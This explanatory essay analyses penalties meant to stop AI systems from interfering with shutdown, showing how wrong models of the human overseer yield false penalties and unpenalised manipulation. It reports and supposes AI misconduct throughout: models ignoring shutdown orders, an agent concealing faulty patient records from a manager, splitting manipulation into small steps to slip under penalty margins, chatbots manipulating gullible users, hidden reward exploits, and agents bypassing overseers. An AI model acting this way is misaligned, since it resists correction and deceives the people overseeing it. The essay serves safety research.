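# How errors in models of human decision-making distort penalties for interfering with shutdown

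## Penalties for interfering with shutdown and the human models behind them

People who run an AI system usually keep the power to stop it. In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design a system that does useful work, stops when the people in charge order it to, and does nothing improper to influence whether they give the order. One proposed remedy is a penalty that lowers the AI's score whenever it interferes with their decision. To compute the penalty, someone has to estimate what the people in charge would have decided if the AI had left them alone, and that estimate depends on assumptions about how people decide. If the assumptions are wrong, the AI may be penalized for harmless actions or manipulate people without being penalized.

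The overseer is the person or group entitled to shut the AI down. Interference is anything the AI does that improperly changes whether the overseer orders a shutdown or whether the order takes effect. Manipulation is interference that changes the overseer's decision. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user no longer wants to leave, which is manipulation. It can also open a new window after the user closes the chat, which blocks the order without changing the user's decision.

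### Why an AI can gain by avoiding shutdown

An AI that scores points for finishing a task has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it won't get them if someone stops it first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, model this in three steps: the AI acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. Suppose the finished task is worth 10 points to the AI, shutdown is worth nothing, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The AI expects 5 points. Now suppose it can put effort into persuading the programmers not to press the button, which lowers the value of the finished task to 9 points but cuts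 the chance of a press to 10%. It then expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the AI does better by taking such an action if the value it assigns to shutdown is low enough. Raising that value is a delicate fix, since too high a value gives the AI a reason to get itself shut down.

The argument depends on the AI's other goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for human preferences, may count against self-preservation. Staying switched on may therefore help with one goal without helping on balance.

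Current systems sometimes fail to stop when ordered to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown orders into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check each order's digital signature. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Without the signature check, the rates were mostly higher. On one set of command-line tasks, Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23% and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason, even after confirming that the order was genuine. On the command-line tasks, though, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious.

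Confusion probably explains part of this. Thorstad recounts an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable models avoided a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining explicitly how to comply. Both experiments also concern orders already given, so they are better evidence about disobedience than about manipulation.

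Penalizing an AI for interfering with shutdown is an obvious way to discourage it, and a penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, observe that a rule against irreversible changes would prevent a robot from ever making an omelette, because making one requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh the damage. Soares and colleagues object that an AI with a reason to mislead its programmers would still have that reason under a penalty for deception, and would also have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception leaves out. They would rather remove the incentive, for instance by making the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

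### The parts of a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues, whose subject is side effects such as broken vases, build a penalty from a baseline, a measure of how far the world has moved from it, and a weight. The same parts serve for shutdown:

score = task reward − λ × | P(stop | the AI's action) − P₀(stop) |

P(stop | the AI's action) is the probability that the overseer orders a stop after what the AI did. P₀(stop) is the baseline, an estimate of that probability without the AI's influence. The bars denote the absolute difference between the two, and λ is the weight on that difference. In the example above, the AI's talk lowered the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, a difference of 0.4, and gained the AI 3.1 points. If λ is above 7.75, the penalty is larger than that gain.

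*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators ends up more able to pursue those goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. The paper therefore penalizes both gains and losses. A penalty for changing the overseer's decision also needs to apply in both directions, because an AI that frightens its overseer into stopping it has interfered too.

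A penalty can also be ineffective if it measures an action's effects too early. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. If the penalty is based on effects only one step ahead, the agent is still running either way, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 unit. If the penalty instead compares disabling the switch with the shutdown itself, it is 250 units at the discount factor used in their experiments. Their trial-and-error learner, which had only the one-step comparison, failed the off-switch test.

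The starting state is often a bad baseline, though a tempting one. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because the meal would count as an irreversible change. A shutdown penalty would go wrong in the same way if the designer used the overseer's original intention as the baseline. If the overseer meant to let the AI run and then changed her mind for good reasons of her own, the AI would have a motive to change it back.

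### Why the baseline needs a human model

In a simulated restaurant, the designer can find out what would have happened without the agent by rerunning the simulation with the agent standing still. Nobody can rerun an overseer's decision this way, so once the AI has acted, the record shows only the decision she made afterward, not the one she would otherwise have made. Blocking a shutdown order at least leaves a trace, because the outcome doesn't match the order, but after successful manipulation the log shows only that the AI complied with the overseer's decision.

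Designers could run trials in which the AI keeps quiet and count how often overseers stop it, but this gives only an average over many situations. To predict what a particular overseer would do in a particular situation, they need a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how an overseer's values and information lead to decisions. The same difficulty arises outside shutdown. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a penalty on recommenders that shift their users' preferences, and this penalty also depends on a model of how users choose, with no ground truth for their preferences.

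Defining "without the AI's influence" as "with the AI silent" would miss manipulation by omission. Carey and Everitt list withholding information among the ways an AI might avoid shutdown, and an AI that hides a fault by saying nothing matches a silent baseline exactly. Influence can also be innocent. Soares and colleagues mention an AI that takes extra care to ensure its helper programs obey shutdown orders, which may reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button, even though the AI has manipulated no one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four factors for deciding what counts as manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to change people, intends to change them, does so covertly, and causes harm. A gap between two probabilities measures none of these directly. To avoid penalizing honest information, a designer has to set the baseline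 at what a properly informed overseer would decide, which requires even more from the human model.

### The noisily rational overseer

The usual human model in this field is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, and makes mistakes that grow rarer as they become more costly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write down the probability that such a person lets an AI continue. One minus that probability is the chance of a stop:

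P(stop) = 1/(1 + exp(u/β))

Here u is how much more the overseer values letting the AI continue than stopping it. It is negative if she thinks continuing would do harm. The noise parameter β sets how random her choices are. When u is zero, she stops the AI half the time, whatever the value of β. When u equals β, she stops it about 27% of the time, and when u is twice β, about 12%. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, always picking the option she values more. As β grows, her chance of stopping the AI approaches 50%.

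*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have used the model to explain how people bet and how they look at adverts, and that it can be derived as the best policy for someone who can put only limited effort into working out which option is better. But people also err in regular ways that the model misses, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a different model to capture them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) acknowledges that we will realistically never have a perfect model of human behaviour. The important questions are therefore which mistakes a designer makes and how they affect the baseline.

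For example, an AI agent might be merging two sets of patient records at a dental practice. At six in the evening, the practice manager has to decide whether to leave it running overnight or stop it. The designer of the penalty could misjudge her in at least four ways.

- **Wrong noise.** The designer assumes that she weighs the choice carefully. She is late for a train, and her decision is close to random. The β in the formula is too small.
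- **Omitted bias.** She hardly ever stops anything that is already running, because a stop would feel like her doing and a mishap in the night would not. Raising β cannot reproduce this habit, since noise pulls every decision towards a coin toss and her bias pulls every decision towards "leave it".
- **Wrong assumptions about knowledge.** The designer supposes that she has read the error log, which lists dozens of duplicate patients. She has seen only the progress bar. The designer's u is the value she would see in continuing if she knew more than she does.
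- **Wrong assumptions about values.** The designer thinks that she mainly wants the records ready by morning. She cares far more that no patient's file ends up in another's. That makes the designer's u too high.

A designer whose model leaves out a person's bias can also mistake that bias for a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a nearby reward rather than a better one beyond her view. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one. In the same way, a designer who watched the practice manager leave one program after another running could conclude that she highly values letting them run.

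### False penalties and missed manipulation

Suppose the agent sends the manager a short, accurate progress report this evening, and she then leaves it running. She would have done so without the report, but the designer's model predicted that she would stop the agent. The difference between the prediction and her decision makes it look as if the report influenced her, so the agent is penalized. This is a false penalty, meaning a penalty for an action that did not interfere.

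In a second version with the same outcome, the AI worded its report to hide the duplicate patients. She let it run because of the report, but would have stopped it after an honest one. The designer's model predicted that she would let it run either way. Because this prediction matches her decision, the AI receives no penalty. This is a missed manipulation, meaning one that is penalized too little or not at all. In both versions the log contains a report followed by a decision to continue. They can be told apart only by what she would have decided after an honest report, which was not observed.

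If λ is large enough, a false penalty can encourage the manipulation that the penalty was meant to discourage. The penalty is smallest when the manager's decision matches the prediction, so an AI whose designer wrongly expects her to shut it down can avoid the penalty by worrying her into doing so.

The manager's actual values and information determine what she would have decided. The designer builds the baseline from a model of her, which may be wrong. The AI acts on its own model of her, which may be less accurate than the designer's, equally accurate or more accurate.

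Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI that inherits a designer's mistake. The AI is supposed to learn what a person wants and to treat her orders as evidence about it. There is a one in ten chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's description of her values, and the AI does not allow for this possibility. In half of the cases with the error, she can see that something is wrong and orders the AI to shut down, but it ignores her because it has misunderstood what she wants. She then loses 50 points, in a game where the best possible result is 2. Her average score is negative whatever orders she gives.

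A different problem arises when an AI understands the overseer better than its designer does. Suppose the agent at the dental practice can predict how the manager will react to each possible wording of its report, and can also compute the penalty for each. Some wordings will sway her in ways the designer's model cannot represent, and those wordings incur the smallest penalties. Soares and colleagues worried about an AI that looks for loopholes in a definition of deception. Errors in the human model create other loopholes even if the definition is sound, and the AI gains the most from them when its own model of the overseer is accurate.

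## How one wrong noise estimate produces both kinds of error

A single wrong number in a human model can produce both false penalties and missed manipulation. In an invented example, the practice manager decides every evening whether to stop the records agent. The designer knows exactly how much she values letting it continue but has the wrong noise parameter, β. Her true β is 2, because she is tired and in a hurry, while the designer's model uses 0.5, which describes a careful person who rarely errs when much is at stake. Stop rates are averages over many evenings with the same stakes, and penalties are in percentage points, before multiplication by the weight λ.

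Designers have many chances to make this mistake. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often omit the noise parameter from the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback, including emergency stops. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring values from behaviour still need the designer to set this parameter.

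### Comparing a prediction with the real decision

One way to build the penalty is to compare the model's prediction with what the manager actually does. Call this the observed-decision penalty:

charge = λ × max(P₀(stop) − P(stop), 0)

P₀(stop) comes from the model and P(stop) from her real decisions. The penalty applies only when the stop rate falls, just as the side-effects measure of Krakovna and colleagues counts lost options but not new ones.

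On some evenings the agent is damaging the records, and u, the value she places on continuing rather than stopping, is −2. She stops it 73.1% of the time. The model predicts 98.2%, so an agent that has done nothing to influence her is penalized for a gap of 25.1 points. On other evenings the work is going well and u is +2. She then stops it 26.9% of the time, mostly out of haste, while the model predicts 1.8%. The agent can therefore talk her out of stopping until the rate has fallen by 25.1 points without being penalized.

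If the manager is the careful one and the designer assumes she is noisy, the errors trade places:

| True β | Modelled β | u | Real stop rate without influence | Predicted stop rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 73.1% | 98.2% | False penalty of 25.1 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | +2 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 25.1 points of manipulation free |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 25.1 points of manipulation free |
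| 0.5 | 2 | +2 | 1.8% | 26.9% | False penalty of 25.1 points |

The two missed manipulations are the same size, but they do different damage. With the hurried manager, the unpenalized manipulation happens on evenings when the agent is doing good work, and it prevents stops that she would have ordered by mistake. With the careful manager, it happens on evenings when the agent is doing harm, and it raises the chance that a harmful agent runs through the night about fifteenfold, from 1.8% to 26.9%. For this penalty, assuming too much noise is therefore more dangerous than assuming too little.

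Ghosal and colleagues give the opposite advice for a different task, inferring what people want from their feedback. They recommend assuming more noise when in doubt. In their simulations, overestimating a person's rationality did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that expects few mistakes treats each one as strong evidence about the person's values. A designer who follows their advice while learning the manager's values, and then reuses the same β to predict her stop rate, risks giving a harmful agent room to manipulate the manager.

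A false penalty can change what the agent chooses because the agent can reduce it by worrying the manager. If she is careful and the agent is useful, the agent does better by worrying her enough that she stops good work 26.9% of the time instead of 1.8%. The penalty would make no difference to the agent's choice if it were the same 25.1 points for every available action.

The formula with the absolute difference penalizes rises in the stop rate as well as falls, so the agent has no reason to push the rate above the prediction. But it makes things worse for the hurried manager on evenings when the work is going well. The agent would face a penalty of 25.1 points before it had done anything, and could remove it by manipulating her until her stop rate fell to the predicted 1.8%. The agent would therefore gain from manipulation that previously had no effect on its penalty.

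The size of the gap depends on the stakes. There is no gap when the manager is indifferent. The gap peaks at about 27 points when u is 1.4 or −1.4, and falls below 5 points by u = 6, because even a hurried person usually gets an obvious decision right.

The mistake would be harmless if the designer had also estimated the manager's values, u, by watching her make hurried decisions and using the same wrong β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong amount of randomness amounts to rescaling a person's values. Only the ratio u/β enters the formula, so a designer whose β is a quarter of the true value predicts as if the stakes were four times as large. But an estimate of u made with that β would also be a quarter of its true size, so the two errors would cancel and the predicted stop rates would be correct. The example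 therefore assumes that the designer learned the manager's values elsewhere, perhaps in an interview over lunch. This is realistic because people can be much more consistent when answering simple questions than when making hurried decisions.

### Taking both numbers from the model

It seems unfair to penalize an agent that has done nothing. The designer can avoid this simply by using the human model to predict the stop rate twice, once if the agent does nothing and once after the agent's action. Call the difference the model-only penalty. If the agent does nothing, the two predictions are equal, so the penalty is always zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) builds a side-effects penalty this way, subtracting the estimated value of inaction from the estimated value of acting and using the same learned functions for both estimates.

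That penalty uses a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The alternative baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted at all, and it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good effects. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. Similarly, an agent at the dental practice might give an honest answer that reassures the manager, then invent a worry to return her stop rate to its earlier level. A stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when it happens, so the agent has no reason to undo it.

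*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that neither baseline guarantees that inaction is safe. A model-only penalty that treats silence as inaction doesn't penalize manipulation by omission, no matter how accurate the human model is.

The wrong β still causes errors, but now they are in the penalty for influence. The hurried manager again has a true β of 2 and a modelled β of 0.5. The records are in a terrible state, and continuing looks to her like a loss of 4. The agent plays down the duplicates until it looks like a loss of 2. Her stop rate falls from 88.1% to 73.1%, a drop of 15.0 points. The model treats her as a careful person who would almost certainly stop the agent in either case, so it penalises the agent for a drop of only 1.8 points.

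If she is nearly indifferent, a remark from the agent that moves the perceived value of continuing from −0.5 to +0.5 lowers her actual stop rate by 12.4 points. The model assumes she is more careful than she is, and a more careful person would change her mind more often, so the model sets the penalty at 46.2 points.

The penalty is about an eighth of the real effect in one case and almost four times it in the other. The modeled stop rate falls steeply around indifference and is nearly flat elsewhere, whereas the manager's real stop rate declines gently over a wide range. The penalty for a small nudge is therefore too large when the perceived value is within about 1.4 units of indifference, and too small beyond that. As a result, the agent incurs the smallest penalty for influencing the manager when she has a strong reason to stop it. If she is careful and the designer assumes she is noisy,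 the errors reverse. The nudge near indifference then changes her stop rate by 46.2 points, but the penalty is 12.4.

The model-only penalty also depends on predicting how each message will affect the manager, and a bias can make that prediction wrong even when β is right. Let β be 1, in the model and in reality, and let u be −1. If the agent sends no message, the manager stops it 73.1% of the time. Suppose the agent instead tells her how disappointed the receptionist will be if the records aren't ready by morning. This appeal adds 3 to the perceived value of continuing without changing its real value, and her stop rate falls to 11.9%. If the designer's model leaves out the effect of such appeals, the penalty for this one is zero. If the model wrongly assigns the same effect to ordinary politeness, the agent gets a 61.2-point penalty for wishing her a good evening.

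The observed-decision penalty gets both cases right. It compares her real stop rate with the predicted 73.1%, so it penalizes the emotional appeal by 61.2 points and the good wishes by nothing. It requires an accurate prediction of what she would do if left alone, but not of how she responds to persuasion. The model-only penalty can still be reasonable when the model gets her usual stop rate somewhat wrong, provided it predicts changes in that rate well. A designer choosing between the penalties should consider which of the two predictions is more reliable.

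Adjusting β cannot repair the model that ignores emotional appeals, because more noise only pulls the predicted stop rate towards 50%, and her actual rate has fallen to 11.9%. Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of repair on simulated people with known biases. Fitting the noise parameter to each person's behaviour improved inferences about what people wanted if they were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help with people who overrate the chance of a good outcome. When that bias was strong, the noisily rational model fitted their behaviour poorly whatever values it assumed.

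### What happens when the agent chooses its messages

An agent that maximizes its score avoids messages that are penalized too heavily and looks for those that are penalized too lightly. It therefore sends under-penalized manipulative messages far more often than it would if it picked messages at random, in which case the two kinds of error might roughly balance over time.

This happens even when the penalties are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, prove that a decision-maker who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option tends to be one whose error was favourable. The effect grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment with 30 of them at about twice the standard deviation of the errors.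 If the agent has 30 equally manipulative ways of wording its report, and the penalty's errors are unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 points, the wording with the lowest penalty will be penalised, on average, about 20 points too little.

The agent can exploit a faulty penalty without knowing that it is faulty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the optimization method only has to be able to produce the relevant behaviour and to favour it. The manipulative message can also cause trouble without being the highest-scoring one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a middling score can slow learning if the system starts out more likely to produce it than the best output.

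*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes both kinds of error in software that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions to improve its score. A corrupted label made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes, so the software deleted the tax rules from the instructions. In another case, a parsing fault gave a high score to instructions with most of their content removed, and the software chose them over every correctly scored alternative. The deleted tax rules show the harm that false penalties do. An agent penalized too heavily for honest progress reports will likewise stop sending them.

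Still, a designer is more likely to notice missing reports than successful manipulation. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant on their shutdown tests if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which two earlier methods, meant to make an AI indifferent to a shutdown order, fail to prevent such manipulation.

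A penalty can also be accurate for almost everyone and still leave a few people open to manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence of what a chatbot can learn in training, but it provides little evidence of how many real people are vulnerable.

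A penalty on a visible sign of bad behaviour can have a similar effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's use of terms connected with exploiting its scoring fell by 61%, while signs of such exploits in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of exploits it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

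### Larger weights and tolerance bands

If the penalty for manipulation is too small, the designer might try a larger λ, which multiplies every penalty by the same factor. Under the observed-decision penalty, 25.1 points of manipulation still go unpenalized, because a larger λ doesn't change a penalty of zero. The false penalty grows, and so does the agent's gain from frightening the manager into stopping it.

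The model-only penalty needs a λ about 8.5 times as large to penalize playing down the duplicates by the correct 15.0 points. At that weight, the remark to the nearly indifferent manager receives a penalty of 392 points, although it actually moved her by 12.4. The emotional appeal that the model ignores still receives no penalty.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested larger penalties in a different setting. They simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the old rules. The model rediscovered about 61% of those loopholes without being told to look for them. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. On three of the regulations, they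 also tried changing the training method, but the most effective change only cut the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%.

Finding a good penalty weight is hard even when the penalty measures the right thing. On one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a weight of 1 earned high rewards but ignored the restriction almost entirely, while agents trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

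Sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. A fixed weight c turns this into minimizing cos x + c sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is within the limit but cos x is at its largest. The right answer lies between these two points, so no fixed weight produces it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly and using a method that enforces it, for example by adjusting the weight during training.

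In the paper's example, the best solution is exactly at the limit. If a designer tells the agent not to lower the predicted stop rate by more than 5 points, the agent may well lower it by the full 5. The limit is therefore only as accurate as the human model used to predict the stop rate.

A tolerance band has the same weakness. It is meant to prevent false penalties by imposing no penalty until the gap exceeds some margin. Suppose the designer adds a margin of 25.1 percentage points to the observed-decision penalty. With the hurried manager, this works perfectly for a harmful agent, which incurs no penalty if it leaves her alone and the right penalty for any manipulation, starting from the first point. But the margin fails badly with the careful manager whom the designer takes to be noisy. Her real stop rate is 98.2% and the prediction is 73.1%, so the agent can push the rate down to 48.0%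 without penalty. A harmful agent then runs through the night 52% of the time instead of 1.8%. To choose a band that helps, the designer would have to know which way the model is wrong, and it would be better to use that knowledge to correct the model.

With the model-only penalty, even a 2-point margin removes the penalty for playing down the duplicates. If the margin applies to each action separately, the agent can also avoid the penalty by splitting its manipulation into small steps. Moving the nearly indifferent manager from −0.5 to +0.5 in one remark would incur a penalty of 41.2 points under a 5-point margin. Ten remarks that each move her by 0.1 would incur none, because each changes the predicted stop rate by less than 5 points. Applying the margin to the running total prevents this, but it requires comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted, which brings back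 the incentive for the agent to undo its own honest influence.

A better-founded fix is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving people a known goal and recording how well they pursue it. In a study with seven people, using the measured values improved inferences from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult to give. It did not make inferences from easy comparisons worse. The equivalent here would be shutdown drills with known stakes.

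Drills would fix the example if the manager were equally noisy every evening. Suppose instead that she is hurried on half of the evenings, with β = 2, and careful on the other half, with β = 0.5. When u is −2, she stops the agent 85.7% of the time on average, and a fitted β of about 1.1 reproduces that average. On a hurried evening, an agent that leaves her alone is penalized for a 12.5-point shortfall in her stop rate. On a careful evening, it can lower her stop rate by 12.5 points without penalty. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting the parameter vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. That would remove both errors if the designer could tell the two kinds of evening apart. If only the agent can tell them apart, it will try to persuade her only on careful evenings.

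## The off-switch game with an overseer who makes random mistakes

The penalties above apply to an agent that leaves the decision to the manager and then influences it, but an agent can also act without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when an agent that wants what its overseer wants would let her decide. The answer depends on how many mistakes the agent expects her to make, so a wrong noise estimate can also make a penalty for bypassing her seem unnecessary when it is needed.

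### The incentive to defer

The game lasts one round. The AI is considering an action worth U to the overseer, compared with doing nothing. She knows U (an assumption that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops), but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI tries to maximize the value to her and has three options. It can act without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer to her by proposing the action and waiting. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

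Let π(U) be the chance that she lets an action worth U go ahead, which is one minus the chance of a stop. Averaged over the AI's belief, deferring is worth E[π(U)U]. Left to itself, the AI would take the better of acting, which is worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The AI defers if Δ is positive. When it expects the action to do good on balance, Δ equals the harm the overseer's stops would prevent minus the good they would prevent.

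A perfectly rational overseer stops only harmful actions, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful (the paper's Theorem 1). This holds even for an AI that is 99.9% sure its action is helpful, because asking has no downside and might prevent a disaster. Neth (2025) objects that an AI might not value learning in this way, or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences.

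Now suppose the AI is certain that the action is worth u. If u is positive, the formula gives Δ = −u(1 − π(u)), and if u is negative, Δ = uπ(u). Neither can be above zero, and each equals zero only if the overseer never makes that mistake. The AI has nothing to learn from her, so any chance of an error makes asking a loss. (The paper prints the two expressions with their conditions swapped, which would contradict its own conclusion.)

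Theorem 2 covers the cases in between, for a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting max(μ, 0) leaves:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(correction)

The overseer corrects the AI when she overrules what it would have done alone, by stopping the action if μ is positive or approving it if μ is negative. The first term is what the AI gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if corrections came at random. The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to approve an action as its value rises, and σ² measures how much the AI still has to learn about that value. If she decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and only the second term remains.

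In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found the exact point at which the two terms balance for a noisily rational overseer. The AI is willing to defer if |μ| is no more than σ²/(2β). Doubling β, the noise the AI expects from the overseer, therefore halves the range of average values μ at which it will defer.

### When the AI trusts itself more than the overseer

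Suppose the records agent wants to delete a batch of files that look like duplicates. Deleting them is worth +10 to the manager if they are duplicates and −10 if they belong to different patients. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that they are duplicates and a 10% chance that they belong to different patients, so deleting them without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average.

If the manager judges correctly with probability p, deferring is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, so Δ = 10p − 9. The agent defers only if the manager is right more often than 90% of the time, and 90% is the agent's own confidence in the action. More generally, if the agent's confidence is q ≥ 1/2, then Δ = 10(p − q).

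For a noisily rational manager, p depends on β:

| β the agent assumes | Chance that she judges correctly | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.93 | +0.93 |
| 4.55 | 90.0% | 8.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 7.81 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 6.31 | −1.69 |

The agent stops deferring at a β of about 4.55. A designer who applied the formula for normal distributions to the mean (8) and standard deviation (6) of the agent's belief would get 2.25 instead. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation still gives about a 9% chance of harm, but the average harm when harm occurs is only 2.8 instead of 10, so asking is worth less.

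*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the need to assume a particular distribution. It represents a person who errs as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed. The AI's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

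Separating the last two numbers matters in the example. If the manager approves good deletions with probability g and stops bad ones with probability s, then Δ = s − 9(1 − g). Wrongly stopping a good deletion counts nine times as much as catching a bad one, because the agent thinks good ones are nine times as common. If she is overcautious and stops every bad deletion and 12% of the good ones, Δ is −0.08 and the agent bypasses her. If she instead approves every good deletion and catches only 5% of the bad ones, Δ is +0.05 and the agent defers.

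So the agent will defer even to a manager who hardly ever stops anything, which makes its willingness to defer weak evidence that her oversight does any good.

### The penalty needed to make deferring worthwhile

The original game has no penalty for bypassing the overseer; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch only as a question for later work. If bypassing carries a penalty c, the agent compares the value of deferring with 8 − c, so it defers if c is larger than −Δ.

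A designer who assumes β = 2 calculates that Δ is +0.93 and sees no need for a penalty. But if the agent believes that β is 5, it will delete the files without asking unless the penalty for doing so is above 0.19. The agent chooses according to its own model of the manager, while the loss from a wrong choice depends on her true β. If the agent believes β is 5 and the truth is 2, bypassing her loses 0.93 on average. If it believes β is 2 and the truth is 5, asking her needlessly loses 0.19.

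The loss can be larger if the agent is overconfident. If 30% of such batches actually belong to different patients, asking a manager with a β of 5 would be worth 1.8 points more than acting alone, but the agent would still bypass her. Carey points out more generally that the theorems guarantee good results only if the AI's beliefs are correct.

A penalty set for one decision may be too small for the next. With β = 5, a penalty of 0.2 is enough when the stakes are plus or minus 10. At plus or minus 5, it must be above 0.84, because the manager makes more mistakes when the stakes are lower. The required penalty also grows as the agent learns. Once the agent is certain that a deletion is worth +10, it will ask the manager only if the penalty is above 1.19.

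However, one penalty works for every belief and every stake. Asking loses, on average, at most the largest value of u(1 − π(u)). For a noisily rational overseer, that maximum is about 0.28β, reached when u is about 1.28β, so any penalty above 0.28β makes deferring better than bypassing her. For actions the AI expects to be harmful, a penalty of the same size on switching itself off makes deferring better than switching off. The threshold is 0.56 for β = 2 and 1.39 for β = 5. A designer who underestimates the noise the AI expects sets this penalty too low by the same proportion.

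Setting this penalty too high does much less harm than setting the observed-decision penalty too high, because an agent that always waits for the overseer never incurs it. The exception is when the overseer shouldn't have an off switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. A penalty large enough to stop the car from bypassing any possible overseer would make it wait for the toddler's decision.

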